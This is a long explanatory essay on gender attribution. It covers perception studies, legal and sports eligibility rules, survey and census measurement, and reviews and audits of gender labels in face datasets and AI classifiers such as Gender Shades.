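People make few mistakes when researchers check their judgments of sex from photographs against the sex of the person photographed. In *What's the difference between men and women?* (1993), Burton, Bruce and Dench reported that viewers correctly classified 96% of the faces of adults whose hair was hidden under swimming caps. *Sex discrimination*, by Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993), reported near-perfect accuracy even when there were few cues from hairstyle, make-up and facial hair.

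To find out which cues viewers were using, Bruce and colleagues then replaced the photographs with three-dimensional laser scans of heads. Accuracy dropped considerably, and they inferred that eyebrows and skin texture matter a lot. People pluck their eyebrows and put make-up on their skin, so a swimming cap doesn't remove everything cultural from a face. But viewers were still quite accurate when they judged by the shape of a scanned head, which is much harder to restyle.

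Later experiments show where the skill runs out:

- In *Sex Categorization of Faces*, people were right about 97% of adult faces but only 71% of children's. Puberty would explain this, since it makes male and female faces less alike. The paper points instead to practice, because people see so many adult faces from birth.
- In *The Other-Race and Other-Species Effect during a Sex Categorization Task*, 16 viewers got 95% of Caucasian faces right, 90% of Asian faces and 65% of chimpanzees. They did better with faces of their own race.
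- *Male or Female?* describes a "male bias" that many experiments have found with real faces too: people mistake women's faces for men's.

The second result is a reason to be cautious about the high scores in general. The results in *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently*, for instance, come from white participants judging white faces.

The brain also responds very quickly to the perceived sex of a face. *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals*, published in February 2026, compared brain activity with people's judgements of the same pictures. For human faces, the activity began to track perceived sex about 86 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This is when the brain starts to respond differently to faces that people see as male and female, which may be well before they decide which one they are seeing. When the comparison covered all 900 pictures,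 including paintings and objects that look like faces, the link was too weak to be reliable.

Adult faces carry a good deal of information about sex, and people are good at using it, which counts against the view that observers have only convention to go on. Kessler and McKenna's finding can still be right, because their drawings tested something different. In the photographs, most of a person's features indicate the same sex, and the score measures how often viewers give the recorded answer. The drawings have no recorded answer, and they combine conflicting features to test which ones decide the viewer's judgment.

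A high score on faces is also weak evidence of accuracy for transgender people, who make up less than 1% of adults in most surveys and so barely affect the score.

### Work, sport and toilets

The people in these experiments picked a word for a picture, and their choice had no consequences. When a real person's gender is disputed, the people deciding may know that person's whole history. Christie Lee Littleton, a transgender woman in Texas, sued a doctor for misdiagnosing her husband, who had died in 1996. She had undergone genital surgery in the 1970s, lived as a woman for 20 years and changed all her government documents, and medical experts testified that she was a woman. In 1999 the chief justice wrote that "there are some things you cannot will into being," and the court ruled that she was male because of her chromosomes and could not sue as a spouse.

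Westbrook and Schilt (2014), in *Doing Gender, Determining Gender*, use her case to argue that theories of gender attribution had paid too much attention to what people can see. Her chromosomes, which nobody in court had seen, outweighed everything people had seen. Westbrook and Schilt therefore use the term "determining gender" to cover face-to-face attribution, court rulings, official policies and the encounters people imagine when they argue about policy.

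Westbrook and Schilt analyzed 191 newspaper articles: 42 about a New York City plan to change the rules for birth certificates, 57 about bills to ban discrimination against transgender people, and 92 about two transgender men who played team sports. They noted which criteria people proposed for deciding who is a man or a woman, and which ones officials adopted. They found that the criteria depended on the setting and on which category a person wanted to join.

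| Setting | Transgender men | Transgender women |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed settings, such as most workplaces | Identity | Identity, though people more often expect genital surgery |
| Single-gender settings, such as toilets and sports | Identity | Identity and genital surgery |
| Heterosexual encounters | Genitals | Genitals, and others often enforce this with violence |

The same person can therefore have two genders on the same day. Kye Allums, one of the athletes, was a man in everyday life but played college basketball on a women's team. He could stay on the team as long as he did not take testosterone or have genital surgery.

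The birth certificate plan shows how a criterion can change when people think about a different setting. In 2006 New York City proposed to let adults change the sex on their certificates without surgery, if they had lived as that gender for two years and doctors and mental health professionals confirmed that they meant the change to be permanent. Early press reports were favourable. Then members of the public called and emailed to ask what the plan would mean for toilets, hospital rooms and prisons. The Board of Health withdrew the plan and kept the surgery requirement.

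Westbrook and Schilt attribute the stricter rules for women's spaces to a belief that women are defenceless and that anyone with a penis is a threat. Opponents of these policies mentioned transgender men in men's spaces only once in all the articles. Sport provides better evidence for this explanation, because officials there justified their rules on grounds of fairness. From 2003 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) required transgender women to have had genital surgery as well as hormone treatment. Removing the testes lowers testosterone, but having a penis gives no athletic advantage, so fairness can't explain the whole rule. Westbrook and Schilt liken this to the overlay drawings, where viewers treated a penis as enough to make a figure male but did not treat a vulva as enough to make it female.

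Newspapers are good evidence of the arguments people make in public but poor evidence of what happens at the door of a toilet, where, as Westbrook and Schilt accept, people mostly go by appearance. The rows on workplaces and heterosexual encounters rest largely on their earlier article, *Doing Gender, Doing Heteronormativity* (2009), which found that genitals matter much more in sexual situations than in other social ones. The newspaper articles also can't show whether the fears about women's spaces were justified. Westbrook and Schilt treat these fears as panics, but their article offers little to persuade a reader who thinks some of them are reasonable.

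Sport has since moved in a direction they did not expect. They argued that institutions that want to recognise transitions cannot use criteria people are unable to change, such as chromosomes. In 2021 the IOC left eligibility for women's events to each sport's federation, but in March 2026 it went back to a single rule. According to *International Olympic Committee announces new Policy*, reprinted by the world hockey federation (FIH), women's events from the 2028 Games onwards are only for "biological females", determined by a one-time test for the SRY gene, which is normally found on the Y chromosome and starts male development. The German broadcaster DW quotes the IOC's view that the gene's presence is "fixed throughout life". The WTA, the women's tennis tour, announced the same test in July, as Reuters reported in *WTA to mandate genetic gender test* (2026).

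The science is disputed. interACT's *Medical consensus builds against “sex testing” in sports* (2026), from a group that campaigns for intersex young people, reports growing opposition to the tests among medical experts, most recently from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. The new rule shows that an institution can stop recognising transitions in one setting, which Westbrook and Schilt thought unlikely. But it is also another example of their main claim, because a runner can be accepted as a woman at an office without a cheek swab.

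### What telephone interviewers heard

In 2014 and 2015, telephone interviewers for a large US health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, had to record each person's sex from the sound of their voice, without asking. In 27 states and one territory, they later asked whether the person was transgender and, if so, whether they were male-to-female, female-to-male or gender nonconforming. For transgender men and women, the survey therefore contains both the person's own account and a stranger's judgement, made before the interviewer had any reason to suspect that the two might differ.

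*Embodiment, Identity, and Gender Regimes in the United States* (Lagos 2019) used this flaw in the survey as a natural experiment. Interviewers recorded 316 of 449 transgender men as female and 510 of 724 transgender women as male. Adjusted to match the population, the shares were 63.6% for the men and 77.9% for the women.

Lagos then compared the interviewers' records with how people rated their own health. Among transgender men, 33% of those whom interviewers had recorded as female said their health was fair or poor, compared with 8% of those recorded as male. This is what one would expect if misgendering damages health, and Lagos predicted the same pattern among transgender women. But in the published article, *Hearing Gender*, transgender women recorded as men were less likely to report poor health than those recorded as women.

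The two unhealthier groups both sounded like women to a stranger. In *Transgender women's and men's health outcomes*, Lagos suggests that sounding like a woman may harm people's health, whatever their gender. This fits the theory of gender as a hierarchy, in which people suffer according to what others presume about them.

One phone call can't have harmed anyone's health much, so the interviewer's record has to stand in for how strangers hear the person every day. The finding about transgender men may also reflect access to medical treatment. Testosterone deepens the voice, so those who sounded male were probably more likely to have had treatment, and people who can get treatment tend to be better off and may be healthier to begin with. Lagos adjusted for age, race, education and whether people had gone without care because of its cost, but none of these directly measures hormone treatment.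 This explanation works less well for transgender women, because oestrogen doesn't raise an adult's voice.

Race also affected interviewers' judgements in *Hearing Gender*. They misclassified Black transgender men more often than any other group. Each person spoke to only one interviewer, so the survey can't show whether a second would have agreed. *Moving Towards Non Binary Gender Identification* (2023) suggests that many would have disagreed. Its listeners heard recordings that gender classifiers were likely to get wrong, and they disagreed with one another as well as with the software.

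Nobody knows how often the interviewers misclassified cisgender people, because the survey had no separate question about these respondents' sex to check the interviewers' records against.

### Scales for femininity and masculinity

The interviewers could only place people in one of two categories. In *Scaling Up*, Magliozzi, Saperstein and Westbrook (2016) proposed adding scales to surveys so that people could record differences within each category. They asked a national sample of US adults to rate how feminine and, separately, how masculine they were, each from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). With two scales, people can rate themselves high on both or low on both, which a single scale from masculine to feminine would not allow.

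The respondents then used the same scales to say how most other people saw them. Sam, for example, might choose 3 and 3 for the first pair and 2 and 5 for the second.

Many women rated themselves as less than very feminine or at least somewhat masculine, and many men rated themselves as less than very masculine or at least somewhat feminine. Some people gave themselves equal scores on both scales, including people who had ticked "male" or "female" without any trouble. A male/female column does not record these differences among women or among men.

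These ratings depend on what people think the words mean. A woman who gives herself a 4 for femininity may be comparing herself with her sister, or with an actress. The second pair of ratings records what people believe others think of them, which may be wrong. The telephone survey was better in that respect because it recorded what a stranger thought.

The scales have proved useful in health research. Hart, Saperstein and colleagues (2019) found in *Gender and Health* that cisgender men who rated themselves as more masculine and cisgender women who rated themselves as more feminine reported better health. Being seen as gender-nonconforming made a difference to reported health only when it clashed with how people saw themselves. Women reported worse health than men only among people with strongly polarised ratings, so the familiar gap, which would appear as a single number in an ordinary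 survey, came from part of the sample.

This seems to conflict with the telephone results, in which transgender women whom interviewers heard as men were the healthier group. But the two findings concern different people, and a person's belief about how others see them may differ from a stranger's judgment. Lagos also used a survey of Minnesota high school pupils that asked separately about gender identity and gender presentation. Among pupils with similar presentation, the likelihood of identifying as transgender still varied by race and ethnicity, so neither answer can replace the other.

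### Two questions on a census form

Lagos advised survey designers to ask for people's sex recorded at birth and then, in a separate question, their current gender. Researchers call this the two-step method. People whose answers differ count as transgender or nonbinary even if they don't use either word for themselves.

Canada used the method in its 2021 census. Statistics Canada counted 59,460 transgender and 41,355 nonbinary people among nearly 30.5 million people aged 15 and over, or about one in 300.

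Because transgender people are a small minority, even rare response errors can greatly inflate their number under this method. In a hypothetical population of a million adults, 4,000 are transgender. If one in 500 of the other 996,000 ticks the wrong box, 1,992 cisgender people will look transgender in the data. If one in 500 transgender people makes a similar mistake, only 8 will be missed. About a third of the people recorded as transgender would then be cisgender, although 99.8% of people had filled in the form correctly. An online survey can catch many of these errors by asking anyone with an unusual pair of answers to confirm them, which is harder on paper.

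This problem was worse in the 2021 census of England and Wales. The form asked for people's sex and then asked those aged 16 and over a voluntary question, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in 2023 that 262,000 people (0.5%) had answered no and another 6% had skipped the question. Of those who answered no, 118,000 did not write in an identity. About 48,000 wrote that they were trans men, 48,000 trans women and 30,000 nonbinary.

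The sociologist Michael Biggs argued that many of the 262,000 had misread the question. People who spoke English poorly were much more likely to answer no. The London boroughs of Newham and Brent, where many residents have another first language, had higher rates than Brighton, which is known for its large LGBT population. The simpler explanation is that people misread a long question in their second language, though Newham may have more transgender residents than anyone had thought. In September 2024 the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics, and the ONS relabelled them "official statistics in development".

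The national total may be closer to the truth than the local figures. Scotland's 2022 census asked people directly whether they considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and 0.44% said yes. But two similar totals may include different kinds of people, and a council planning services in Newham would need the local figure.

Neither of the two steps records how other people see someone. In Lagos's data, interviewers' classifications differed from the person's own answer for 826 of 1,173 transgender men and women, about 70%. Viewers of the swimming-cap photographs got 4% wrong. Both figures are plausible, because people classify one another quickly and mostly agree when a person's features all suggest the same gender, as most people's do. When the features conflict, the result depends on who is deciding and why. The interviewers relied on voice, the Texas court on chromosomes, most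 of the German viewers on a penis in a drawing, and Allums's basketball team on whether he had started testosterone. The IOC now relies on a gene.

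## Reviews of research papers and datasets

The people who label faces for a dataset also follow rules for telling men from women. The researchers who hire them could write those rules down, and several reviewers have checked whether they do.

The reviewers use a method called content analysis. They choose a set of papers or datasets and write a list of questions to answer about each one, such as whether a paper allows for more than two genders. Answering the questions is called coding, and it lets the reviewers report the percentage of papers or datasets with each answer.

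The percentages describe what researchers wrote, not what their systems do to people. A classifier may label a trans woman correctly even if its developers never thought about trans people, or misgender her even if they wrote carefully about gender. The reviewers also start from the view that gender is socially constructed, so a reader who agrees with Byrne that sex is binary won't think a binary label is a mistake. But that reader can still learn from the counts, because many of the papers gave no definition at all, not even one like "the kind of gamete a body is organised to produce".

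### Papers on gender classifiers

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) coded whether each paper reviewed treats gender as binary, with only two categories; as immutable, so that nobody can change category; and as physiological, so that the body determines the category. These three questions come from sociologists' accounts of how people ordinarily think about gender.

Keyes searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences in pattern recognition and found 58 papers involving gender classification, published between 1995 and 2017. Gender classification was the main subject of 28 of them. The other 30 used it to test a more general technique.

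| Assumption | Gender as main subject (28) | Gender as a test case (30) | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 26 | 29 | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 20 | 22 | 72.4% |
| Physiological | 23 | 12 | 60.3% |

The three papers that Keyes didn't code as binary had not proposed a third gender. They just never made their assumptions clear.

The binary figure is the most reliable, since a paper that lists "male" and "female" as its only labels leaves little to interpret. Judging whether a paper treated gender as immutable took more guesswork. One team wrote of a picture labelled female that "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes took this as a sign that the team hadn't considered that the person might be trans. That is probably true, but the team could also have been right about the picture. Keyes did the coding alone, so the 72.4% depends heavily on one reader's judgement.

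Keyes also reviewed 12 papers from human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. These papers used gender classifiers as a tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or described the assumptions about gender built into the classifier, although many had a section on limitations. One used the commercial service Face++ to infer gender, "i.e., male or female", and race, "limited to Asian, Black, and White", evidently treating the three races as a restriction but not the two genders.

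Some of these researchers did check their software. One team reported that the software's average confidence in its gender labels was 95.22%, but this doesn't measure how often the labels were right. Another team looked for Twitter users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mother", and the software labelled 82% of these 2,433 people female. Of 2,033 people who used words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% male. The label therefore conflicted with the self-description of about one person in six, though some of these people may have had a profile picture of somebody else.

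Keyes inferred that gender classifiers would misgender many trans people, and concluded that designers should stop building such classifiers. Keyes's review couldn't show how often this misgendering happens. Keyes asked for a test on pictures of trans people, and Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker ran one the following year.

### Face databases

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, reviewed the databases that such classifiers learn from. They gathered 277 facial analysis papers from 2014 to 2019, listed every database the papers mentioned, and kept the 92 that consisted of pictures of people and came with documentation. Of these, 34 had no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The remaining 33 labelled every image by gender, and 15 of them also labelled race.

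For only four of the 33 did the builders describe how anyone had decided which gender label a picture should get:

- PubFig's builders paid Mechanical Turk workers and kept a label only if all three workers agreed. Oddly, the labels were "male" and "attractive woman", with no plain "female".
- Family101's builders had workers find pictures of celebrity families, with labels such as "son" and "wife".
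- The builders of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' photographs, went by names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance.
- IBM's Diversity in Faces combined a software estimate with the answers of paid workers.

Only the last two gave any source for the categories themselves, and Scheuerman and colleagues counted even a builder's claim to expertise as a source. Both also called the binary a limitation but kept it. The parliamentary set's builders explained that the classifiers and benchmarks they were evaluating used two labels. That is a fair reason, since a classifier can't be scored on a label it never gives. IBM's researchers let their software give a number between 0 and 1 instead of a word, but this still places everyone on a line from male to female.

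Database builders seem to have found race harder to classify than gender. Six of the 15 databases with race labels came with a description of the labelling, a much higher share than for gender. The categories ranged from two in one database ("Caucasian" and "Moroccan") to seven in another. The builders of CMU PIE recorded people's sex but wrote that they had not yet decided whether to record race.

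When a database doesn't document how its gender labels were assigned, someone who downloads it years later can't tell whether an "F" is what a volunteer wrote on a form or what a stranger guessed from a photograph. The missing documentation doesn't prove that the builders were careless. Many early databases contain studio photographs of volunteers, and the builders may have asked them their gender.

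### Papers on gender bias in language technology

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, coded 176 papers about gender bias in software that processes language, such as translation programs. They collected 126 in mid-2020, mostly from the bibliography of an earlier survey. In September 2021 they searched for newer papers and drew 50 at random from the results.

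| | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considered only men and women | 93.6% | 82% |
| Did not explicitly define gender | 49.2% | 48% |
| Acknowledged that gender is not binary, but used a binary method | About a fifth | About a third |

In the first round, Devinney and colleagues coded all but eight papers as "only men and women", and seven of those eight were too vague for them to tell what gender meant. In the second, nine papers allowed for more genders in theory, but more than half of those had trouble doing so in practice, for instance because their data included few nonbinary people. Papers left gender undefined about as often in both rounds. There does seem to have been some progress, although the second sample is small and the two rounds used different search methods.

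Researchers who leave gender undefined still need a stand-in for it, such as pronouns, first names or lists of gendered words, because a program can't look up the gender of a word. One widely used list of words "associated with gender by definition" includes "uterus" and "testosterone". Another paper counted "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as an appropriate analogy. Others dismissed the sentence "he gave birth" as "meaningless" or "nonsensical", though some trans men do give birth. These researchers were trying to remove stereotypes from software, but they used tools built on the assumption that a person's pronoun always matches a particular kind of body.

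Some researchers justified using binary gender by citing other researchers' work. One team wrote that "we follow the literature and address only binary gender". Another used two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that this was not a rejection of nonbinary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that it is still a rejection. That seems harsh on a team that needs to compare its results with earlier ones, but if every team reasons this way, new datasets will continue to include only two genders.

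*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) reports that most research on gender bias still compares cisgender women with cisgender men. It adds that the few papers that go beyond everyday ideas of gender mainly concern bias against LGBTQIA+ people, which researchers tend to treat as a separate topic. This is an expert's description of the field, not a new count, so it can't show whether the 82% has fallen since 2021.

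### Two hundred million labels by machine

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which researchers use to train models such as CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (October 2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the perceived gender of the people in these pictures. They wanted to find out how much of the bias in such models comes from the training data.

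1. A detection program drew boxes around 276.8 million people. The team dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software no longer agreed reliably with human labels below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes.
2. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, labelled a sample of 3 million boxes. The options were "female", "male", "mixed" for a box containing people of different genders, and "unclear" for one with no visible person or no gender cues.
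3. The team picked 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label, on which all three models agreed. (For "mixed", which was rare, they also accepted two votes out of three.)
4. They trained a classifier on 80% of these and ran it on all 199.9 million.

The classifier matched the three models' labels on 97.2% of its test images, which were all boxes on which the models had mostly agreed. It scored 95% on a separate dataset with human labels. Two people also labelled 648 of the LAION pictures. They never said "male" where the classifier said "female", or the reverse, but the classifier sometimes assigned a gender where they chose "unclear", for example from the clothes of someone who was mostly hidden.

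Sam, with short hair, a suit jacket and eye make-up, fits this scheme badly. The label "unclear" is for pictures without gender cues, but Sam has plenty of cues, and they conflict. If the three models had given Sam different labels, step 3 would have kept Sam out of the training data. The classifier would still have labelled Sam, after being trained on people to whom all three models gave the same label.

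This may not matter much for the team's purpose. They found that about 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Pictures with crime-related words in their captions showed men 57% more often than expected from men's share of the whole collection, and showed people the software perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often than expected from theirs.

They then took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and calculated what share of the pictures captioned with each word showed women. These shares predicted which words CLIP associates more with women than with men. For CLIP, a straight line through the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test images. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, it accounted for about 64%. One of the three labelling models also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures, so shared errors could have inflated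 that figure. The CLIP result is more reliable because it also held on images with human labels.

Perceived gender is the right attribute to record for this purpose, because a model that associates crime with men learns to do so from people who look like men.

Girrbach and colleagues gave two reasons for recording only two genders. The first was that visual cues usually lead people to see a man or a woman and can't reveal a nonbinary identity. But as they say themselves, a picture can't reveal a man's identity either. This is a good reason to label perceived gender instead of identity, but it doesn't explain why there should be only two labels. Their second reason was that models and human annotators use the label "nonbinary" too rarely for it to be workable.

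### How rarely anyone chooses "nonbinary"

For *FACET* (2023), Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta hired trained reviewers in six countries to describe about 50,000 people in photographs. The reviewers could say that a person had more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes or attributes outside the gender binary, or choose "unknown" if they couldn't tell. They chose "male" for about 33,000 people, "female" for 10,000 and "unknown" for 6,000, and placed 95 people (0.2%) outside the binary.

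*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models such as InternVL2-8B rarely label anyone "nonbinary" in pictures generated by other models.

These results are hard to interpret because nonbinary people don't look any particular way. FACET's 0.2% is close to the 0.14% of Canadians who were nonbinary in the 2021 census, but there is no reason to think the reviewers picked out the right people. The people in the generated pictures have no gender identity, so nobody can say how many nonbinary labels InternVL2-8B should have given. The model may rarely output "nonbinary" even for androgynous people, or image generators may rarely produce pictures of them.

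A rare label can still be useful because it can reveal a possible difference in performance that wouldn't show up with only two labels. Gustafson and colleagues tested a program that finds people in a photograph and traces their outlines. It found people outside the binary about as well as it found everyone else, but traced them less accurately. Its average tracing score was 63.0 for them, compared with 72.2 for people with more stereotypically male attributes and 70.8 for those with more stereotypically female ones. That group included at most 95 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

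FACET also shows how machine labels can start to displace human ones. The LAION classifier agreed with only 90% of FACET's gender labels, and several other models had similar rates of agreement. Girrbach and colleagues looked at some of the disagreements, found the human labels "unintuitive", and concluded that about 10% of FACET's gender labels were noise. They may be right, since Gustafson and colleagues combined three reviewers' answers for skin tone but describe no such step for gender. Still, a label for perceived gender is supposed to record what a person perceived. If researchers trust the models whenever the two differ, the labels will end up recording the models' predictions.

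### What a limitations paragraph changes

In March 2025, Girrbach and colleagues wrote that good practice with pictures of real people is to let them state their own gender. They considered it more acceptable to label generated pictures, where no real person can be misgendered. By October, much the same team had labelled the gender of the real people in LAION-400M, whom they had no way of asking. As precautions, they share the labels only on request, rule out uses such as surveillance, and report results only for groups. They also concede that using two genders contributes to the erasure of nonbinary people, but they kept the two-gender labels.

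Devinney and colleagues found that most such acknowledgements are a sentence or two long, often in a footnote. One paper recommended that future work consider nonbinary genders, but defined gender bias as a preference for "one gender over the other". Devinney and colleagues gave more credit to authors who named a specific obstacle, such as having too few examples of pronouns like "ze" in their data.

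*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders that language models assume for different occupations with official US employment figures, which count only men and women. It says that gender identity is not binary and leaves other genders to future work. Without official figures for nonbinary workers, the researchers could not make the same comparison for them, but they could still have counted how often a model wrote about a nonbinary person in each occupation.

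Other researchers have renamed the labels. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) replaced "female" and "male" with "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine", and added "unknown". It kept the two-way split so that the new labels would work with older ones such as "woman" and "boy". *VisoGender* (2023) likewise labels "perceived gender presentation" as masculine or feminine and makes no claim about identity. The new names are more accurate and make it clearer to users that the column is not a record of identity. Sam would still get an "M" or an "F", unless an annotator chose "unknown".

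Like the older papers, some recent work shows less doubt about gender than about race. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) used the FairFace model to label people's gender and ethnicity, and a human annotator corrected its apparent mistakes. When the annotator wasn't confident, the person's ethnicity was labeled "Unsure". The paper describes no such option for gender, which was labeled either male or female.

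Acknowledging that gender is a social process makes a difference when researchers act on it early enough to change what they measure. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), language models guessed the gender of imaginary children from their writing. Following guidelines for reporting sex and gender in research, the paper defines gender as the category a model attributes to the writer and codes the answers as girl, boy or nonbinary. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) studies how people and models associate descriptions of bodies with gender, which doesn't require assigning anyone a gender. These two papers can't show how common the practice has become.

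Devinney and colleagues give an example from their own research on news articles. They created a category for people who were neither men nor women, but found that it mostly contained groups of men and women together. The articles hardly mentioned nonbinary people. The researchers could have reported this as a limitation, but they noticed it early enough to collect a different set of texts that did mention nonbinary people.

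## Tests of gender classifiers and image models

Auditors measure how often software gives people the wrong gender label by comparing its labels with a separate record of each person's gender. Some auditors based that record on how people looked to an observer, and others on what people said about themselves.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in the spring of 2017. The face collections researchers normally used for such tests consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. In one, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could do badly on this group and still have excellent average accuracy.

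Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 politicians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale of skin types. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The table gives the share of each group that got the wrong gender label.

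| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of each label that was wrong. But they add up to the overall error rates only as shares of the people in each group.)

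Darker women made up 21.3% of the politicians and at least 61% of each classifier's errors. One possible reason was that portraits from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and the politicians had a wide range of skin types. Every South African politician whom Microsoft's classifier misclassified was a darker woman, so portrait quality can't be the whole explanation. Skin colour itself may not be either, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that were rare in the training data. For example, a classifier trained mostly on images of long-haired women might do badly on women with cropped hair, whatever their skin colour.

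"Gender Shades" used the classifiers' two labels to record each politician's perceived gender. IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women therefore measures how often its classifier disagreed with observers who could also see the politician's name and title. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that none of the companies explained whether they were classifying gender identity or biological sex.

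These figures are out of date. Celis and Keswani mention in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) that the three companies' tools later became more accurate on images of minorities. By the time Rondina, Vinci and colleagues chose services for the audit in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), which they first presented in 2023, Microsoft's service no longer returned a gender and IBM had deprecated its service.

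They tested Amazon's and Clarifai's instead and found a similar gap for males with Down syndrome. Both services correctly labelled 85% of the 100 males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of other males. Every male with Down syndrome whom the services mislabelled was a child or teenager. People also find children's faces hard to classify, so age may account for part of the gap. Some of the wrong labels had confidence scores of at least 99%, the threshold Amazon advises for sensitive uses, so a customer who followed that advice would have accepted them.

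### Photographs with self-applied hashtags

Scheuerman and colleagues studied how such services handle transgender and nonbinary people. Because an observer's guess at someone's gender would have been a poor guide, they relied on hashtags that people had put on their own pictures. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags. Three of the hashtags, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, are for people who are not simply men or women (an agender person has no gender). Every photograph showed a single clear face without heavy filters, so the conditions for analysis were good.

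| Hashtag | Average correct | Microsoft | IBM | Clarifai | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 100% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| #man | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 87.1% | 94.3% | 77.4% | 90.6% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 72.8% | 71.4% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros occur because the services were designed to return only two labels. Average accuracy is about 51% if all seven hashtags count equally.

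Hashtags are an imperfect source of ground truth. Many trans men also call themselves men, so the #man row is not a sample of cisgender men only. Including trans men in that row would, if anything, make the gap between the rows look smaller than it is. Some people who use #transman are also nonbinary. People who tag selfies in public may also look different from trans people who don't, for instance because they are documenting an early stage of transition, so the services could have performed better or worse on these photos than they would on a random sample.

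The two audits also differed in which error was more common. All three classifiers in *Gender Shades* labelled women "male" more often than they labelled men "female". Kessler and McKenna found a similar lean towards "male" with their drawings. On the Instagram photographs of trans people, the more common error was to label a trans man "female". Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training pictures of men covered a narrower range of appearances than those of women, but they could not check because they had no access to the companies' data.

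The services also tagged pictures with words for what they seemed to contain, such as "beard" or "dress". Unlike a gender classifier, a tagging system assigns each tag separately, so it can tag one person as both "man" and "woman". Microsoft's service correctly classified a muscular trans man with glasses as male but tagged him "man" and "woman". It tagged a woman with long dark hair and a low-cut red dress "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". For one picture, Amazon's classifier gave "female" a score of 0.992, while its tagging system gave the same word 0.612.

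The tag "man" is wrong for the woman in the red dress, so these tags are not a subtler account of gender. They do show that a classifier's forced choice can hide a contradiction that appears in the output of another system from the same company.

### More data or another category

In both audits the errors fell mainly on minorities, but the remedies differ. One of the classifiers' two labels was correct for darker-skinned women, and the classifiers gave that label to nearly all lighter-skinned women. More training photographs of darker-skinned women should therefore help. The companies' tools later improved, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show which changes caused the improvement.

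A classifier whose only labels are "male" and "female" will misclassify nonbinary people no matter how many photographs it is trained on. For trans men, the correct label exists, so training on more photographs of them should reduce the errors. But some trans men, particularly before any medical treatment, look much like some cisgender women. When two people of different genders look alike in a photograph, no classifier can label both correctly from the photograph alone.

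Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, treated the lack of a nonbinary category as a problem that data could solve. Their two-label classifier correctly labelled 94% of an ordinary set of faces, but only 52% of a new test set in which 40% of the photographs showed nonbinary people. They then added a third label, "non-binary", and retrained the classifier with photographs of nonbinary people. Their best version correctly labelled 92% of the nonbinary test photographs and 90% of all test photographs.

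The nonbinary photographs behind this seemingly complete success showed only 67 people, public figures from a Wikipedia list, with about 30 pictures of each. Wu and colleagues do not state whether the same people appeared in both the training and test photographs. If they did, the classifier could have scored well by learning to recognise 67 faces. The list also includes well-known drag performers, so the classifier may have learned to spot stage make-up, which most nonbinary people don't wear.

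Wu and colleagues acknowledge that gender identity isn't necessarily tied to appearance, a problem that even a flawless version of the experiment would not solve. A third label can only mean "looks like the nonbinary people in the training set". Sam, who looks androgynous, might be labeled correctly, but a cisgender woman with the same haircut and jacket might get the same label, and a classifier that used to label her correctly would then misgender her. For future work, Wu and colleagues planned to place faces on a scale from feminine to masculine, which would at least describe something that a photograph can show.

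### Tools that guess gender from names

Parents usually choose names to suit a child's sex, so software can use names to guess gender. Most of these tools look up the name in a reference list, such as US records of baby names. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%.

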